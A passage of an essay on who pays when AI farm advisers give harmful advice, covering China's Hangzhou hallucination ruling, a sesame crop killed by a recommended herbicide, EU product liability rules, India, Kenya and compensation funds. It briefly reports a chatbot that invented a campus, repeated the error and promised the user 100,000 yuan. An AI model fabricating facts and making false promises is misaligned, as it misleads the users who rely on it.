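Suppose 5% of crops would fail anyway, and the wrong herbicide raises the failure rate to 95%. If a treated crop fails, the chance that the herbicide killed it is about 95% (0.90 / 0.95), which should satisfy a court. Now suppose bad fertiliser advice raises the risk of losing most of a crop from 10% to 15%. If 1,000 farmers follow it, 150 will lose most of a crop instead of 100. The advice caused 50 of those losses, but the chance that it caused any particular farmer's loss is only a third, so none of the 150 could win on these figures alone.

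The farmer also has to estimate what the lost harvest would have been worth, often without sales records from earlier years. Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. If she has an even chance of winning $300 for her crop, and the case costs her $200 whether she wins or loses, she loses $50 on average by suing.

### The Hangzhou ruling

The Hangzhou Internet Court gave China's first ruling on liability for an AI "hallucination", according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. A man had asked a general chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it repeated the error, offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400) and lost.

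Many reports date the ruling to January 2026, but *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), a legal analysis by King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025. Neither side appealed.

The court held that the chatbot's offer didn't bind the company. It also classified generated content as a service, not a product. The second ruling matters more for farmers, because Chinese law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, while a service provider pays only if it was at fault.

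According to Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, the court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, and that the information it generates isn't usually very dangerous in itself. The court also reasoned that the company can't adequately foresee or control each answer, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

Most of these reasons are weaker for a dedicated pesticide adviser. It has a specific purpose, the product's label provides a standard, and a wrong dose can poison someone. The deployer can't foresee every answer, but it can block any dose above the label's limit. A later court could therefore treat such an adviser differently without rejecting the Hangzhou reasoning, though the worry about holding back the industry would still apply.

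The company won on the question of fault because its welcome page, user agreement and chat screen all carried notices about possible errors, and it had taken standard measures to improve accuracy, including retrieval. The user also failed to prove any loss.

### Would the sesame farmer win?

Wu's case looks considerably stronger.

| Step | University case | Sesame case |
|---|---|---|
| Product or service | Service, so the user had to prove fault | Probably the same, because this was apparently a general app too |
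| Warnings | General notices were enough | Small print at the top of the chat, but no warning about the herbicide |
| Accuracy measures | Retrieval and other safeguards | Answers drawn from public web pages, with other safeguards unknown |
| Causation | The false answer didn't affect his decision | He sprayed what the plan recommended |
| Loss | No evidence of any | About 150,000 yuan of sesame |

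His best argument concerns the warnings. According to CTILS, the Hangzhou court said that when a professional question involves personal or property safety, the provider must give a conspicuous warning at an appropriate time and place. A question about spraying herbicide over a whole field clearly qualifies. The company could reply that its small print was similar to the notices that satisfied the court in Hangzhou, but those notices accompanied a question about a university.

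The argument about accuracy is less certain. IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reports that the app's staff said it had no knowledge base. Wu could cite this and argue that a careful company would check a herbicide against the crop. The company could answer that other general chatbots also rely on the web, and the Hangzhou court measured general services against the market average. By that standard, a company can skip an easy and obvious check as long as its competitors skip it too. The court did expect more of services in fields such as healthcare, but apparently didn't mention farming.

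Wu's loss of physical property also helps his case. The man in Hangzhou claimed for a missed opportunity and the cost of checking facts, which lawyers call pure economic loss, so the court refused to infer from the harm alone that the company had acted unlawfully. Wu shouldn't face that obstacle, but he would still have to prove fault.

Wu could probably prove causation, since he had the chat, and agricultural technicians confirmed that fomesafen kills sesame. But the company could argue that he should have read the label or tested a small strip, and a Chinese court can reduce compensation when the claimant was partly to blame. If the court found Wu 40% responsible for a loss of 150,000 yuan, he would receive 90,000 yuan. It might also deduct the harvesting costs he saved and the value of any replacement crop.

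Few smallholders would have such good evidence, or a loss large enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union is taking the opposite approach to the Hangzhou court. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Some countries will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

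Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. An organisation that puts its name on a product counts as a manufacturer, so if the model inside a ministry's or NGO's own-brand chatbot is defective, that organisation could be liable along with the model's developer. The farmer could claim the whole amount from either. An NGO that paid her could then seek a contribution from the developer, though a small charity might struggle to get one from a large AI company.

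The rules can cover a free service if somebody supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". The preamble gives sponsored products and publicly funded services as examples. It is less clear whether a charity's free chatbot would count. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial adviser is liable for defects in that software.

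The main problem for farmers is that the directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not "property used exclusively for professional purposes". A field of sesame grown for sale seems to fit that exclusion. If Wu had farmed in Europe, he would probably have had no claim under the directive, even though it doesn't require claimants to prove fault.

A family that eats some of its maize and sells the rest has a better argument, because the directive covers property with both private and professional uses. A subsistence farmer could therefore have more protection than a commercial neighbour who lost the same crop to the same advice. Courts will have to decide how much of a crop a family must eat for the crop to count as mixed use. Anyone who falls ill after spraying can claim for the illness, whether the crop was for eating or for sale.

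Another difficulty is that the preamble treats software, but not information, as a product. This follows a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper, whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

A deployer could argue that a wrong dose is likewise just bad information. The farmer could reply that the software generated the answer for her while running, and that no author wrote it. The preamble partly supports her, because it holds manufacturers responsible when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Her argument seems somewhat stronger, but no court has yet applied the new rules to an LLM's answer.

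If the directive does apply, it would help a farmer who has no copy of the conversation. Once she has shown enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. The deployer can't avoid liability by pointing to its terms of use or blaming the shop, although her own carelessness can reduce her compensation.

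The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

### Is farm advice high-risk under the AI Act?

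The EU's AI Act is designed to prevent harm rather than compensate for it, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A chatbot that tells farmers how much pesticide to spray probably isn't high-risk, because farming isn't among the Act's eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement (Lewis Silkin, a law firm, 2026). An AI that decides which farmers get a subsidy could be, because the list includes access to essential public services.

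An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that selects areas of land for chemical spraying, which may be a safety component because it could endanger people nearby. Drone AI that forecasts yields or optimises irrigation generally isn't one. A chatbot that writes a plan for a person to carry out is harder to describe as part of a machine. If it sent the plan straight to a drone, it might be high-risk, but only if that kind of drone needed an outside safety assessment.

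Authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). These rules generally require a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, which wouldn't have helped Wu because he knew he was using one.

### India and Kenya

European law doesn't protect a farmer who uses an adviser in Bihar or Embu. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 offers a cheaper route than the ordinary courts, and farmers can use it for commercial crops. In a 2012 case under an earlier version of the Act, the Supreme Court held that growers who had bought defective seed were consumers. But the Act's definition of a service excludes anything provided free, and its definition of a product refers to goods in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which doesn't obviously include software.

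An Indian farmer could therefore claim for losses on a commercial crop, but probably not against a free adviser. The farmer could still sue for negligence in a civil court, though this is likely to be slow. A European farmer may be able to claim against a free adviser, but probably not for losses on a commercial crop.

Kenya's constitution appears to offer more protection. Article 46 gives consumers a right to compensation for loss or injury from defects in goods or services, and it applies to both public and private bodies. But it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect, and the farmer would still need evidence of what the chatbot told her.

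### What human advisers answer for

California has some of the strictest rules for human advisers. Anyone who recommends a pesticide for a particular farm generally needs a state licence, which requires relevant education, an exam and continuing training. The adviser must sign a written recommendation that identifies the crop, the pest, the place and the dose. If the crop dies, the farmer has a record of the advice and the name of the person responsible for the advice.

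An LLM adviser could reproduce most of this. It could send every pesticide answer as a text that states the crop, product and dose, so that even a farmer who asked by voice has a record. An agronomist could sign each permitted combination of crop, product and dose, since no one could sign millions of separate answers. The service could then refuse to recommend any other combination.

A licence doesn't guarantee good advice. In Uganda, certified dealers knew more than uncertified ones but weren't clearly more likely to advise their customers. The written record may be more useful to a farmer than the licence.

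The product label also helps determine who pays. US federal law forbids farmers to use a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, so a farmer who follows an AI's advice over the label may be breaking the law herself. But the label also gives her a clear standard for showing that the advice was wrong. Labels are less useful for this where shops sell pesticide in unmarked bottles.

When a product's label is wrong, the manufacturer may have to pay. Texas peanut farmers said the herbicide Strongarm had damaged their crops, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. It turned out to be unsuitable for alkaline soils. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law didn't automatically block their claims. An AI adviser that repeated such a label accurately would have a good defence.

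Public extension agents are probably the least accountable for bad advice. California exempts agriculture officials and University of California staff from its licensing requirement when they advise farmers as part of their official duties. Many governments also have some legal protection against claims over careless advice, and an agent who gives advice in the field leaves no record. Holding a free AI adviser to a much higher standard than the agent it supplements would be odd if their mistakes reached equally many farmers, but an agent's mistake reaches a few hundred and a model's can reach a million.

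### Who should pay?

| Approach | Who bears the loss | What it encourages | Effect on free services |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | The farmer | More notices | Almost none |
| Fault liability | The farmer, unless she proves carelessness | Standard checks and good records | Moderate legal costs |
| Strict liability | The deployer or developer | Safer answers, but also more refusals | Could close small services |
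| Liability insurance | The insurer, in return for premiums | Whatever checks the insurer demands | Depends on the premium |
| No-fault fund | Whoever pays into the fund | Little, unless contributions rise with losses | Small if losses are rare |

Disclaimers are the worst option for farmers, but they often work for companies. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the English case that established liability for careless advice, the bank still won because it had given its advice "without responsibility". Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that Chinese providers with repeated warnings and reasonable safeguards have so far defended claims successfully. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese press comment that users should check important information against several sources, but many smallholders use an AI adviser because they don't have several sources. A deployer should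 get more credit in court for a specific warning, such as "this kills beans", than for a general one.

Fault liability is fairer, but it encourages care only if farmers claim. Suppose a service's mistakes ruin 100 crops a year, each worth $300, for a total loss of $30,000. An extra check would cost the deployer $10,000 a year and prevent half of that loss, so it is worthwhile, and a court might well call it careless to do without it. But if only one farmer in twenty recovers her loss, the deployer pays $1,500 a year in compensation, and the check would save it only $750.

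Strict liability would make claims easier, and the deployer can spread the cost of a loss, which one family can't. The usual objection, which a judge at the Hangzhou court raised in a comment on the case, is that it would discourage innovation. A more specific objection is that it penalises bad answers but not harmful refusals. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions about doses, a deployer under strict liability could owe money to the 100 farmers its adviser misled by answering, but nothing to the 330 or so whom shops would mislead if it refused. Its lawyers would therefore tell it to refuse, which is a serious problem for a charity that earns nothing from answering.

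Insurance would replace an unpredictable bill with a regular premium, and an insurer could require a dose limit before offering cover. But the insurer would have to set the premium with very little data on how often advice ruins crops. Weather-index insurance, which pays farmers when rainfall is too low, wouldn't cover a herbicide mistake.

A no-fault fund looks like the best way to compensate farmers quickly. The farmer would have to show that she followed recorded advice and lost a crop, without proving that anybody was careless. The cost depends heavily on how often this happens. For a service with a million users and an average loss of $300:

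| Farmers who lose a crop to bad advice each year | Cost of payments per user |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.30 |
| 1 in 100 | $3.00 |

A large phone advice service costs around $2 per farmer per year to run, so the fund would be cheap in the first case and unaffordable in the third. The expense in the third case doesn't justify going without a fund, because farmers already lose an average of $3 each when a service ruins one user's crop in every hundred. The deployer should fix such a service or close it. Inspections and administration would add to these figures. A single mistake that ruined 10,000 crops would cost $3 million at once, so a small fund would need a guarantee from a government or donor.

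A compensation fund could cover only losses that an inspector can confirm, such as a crop that dies within days of spraying or a poisoning treated at a clinic. Inspectors couldn't identify the farmers who lost part of a harvest to poor fertiliser advice. Some people would make false claims, though an agronomist can often tell herbicide damage from drought damage.

The EU directive allows countries to create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody is liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt. Schemes covering free services in poor countries may need public or donor money at first. Deployers should contribute more as the losses from their advice rise, so that they still have an incentive to be careful. The scheme should also be able to recover its payments from any deployer or developer that skipped a standard check. It could bring such a case on behalf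 of hundreds of farmers, few of whom could afford to sue alone.
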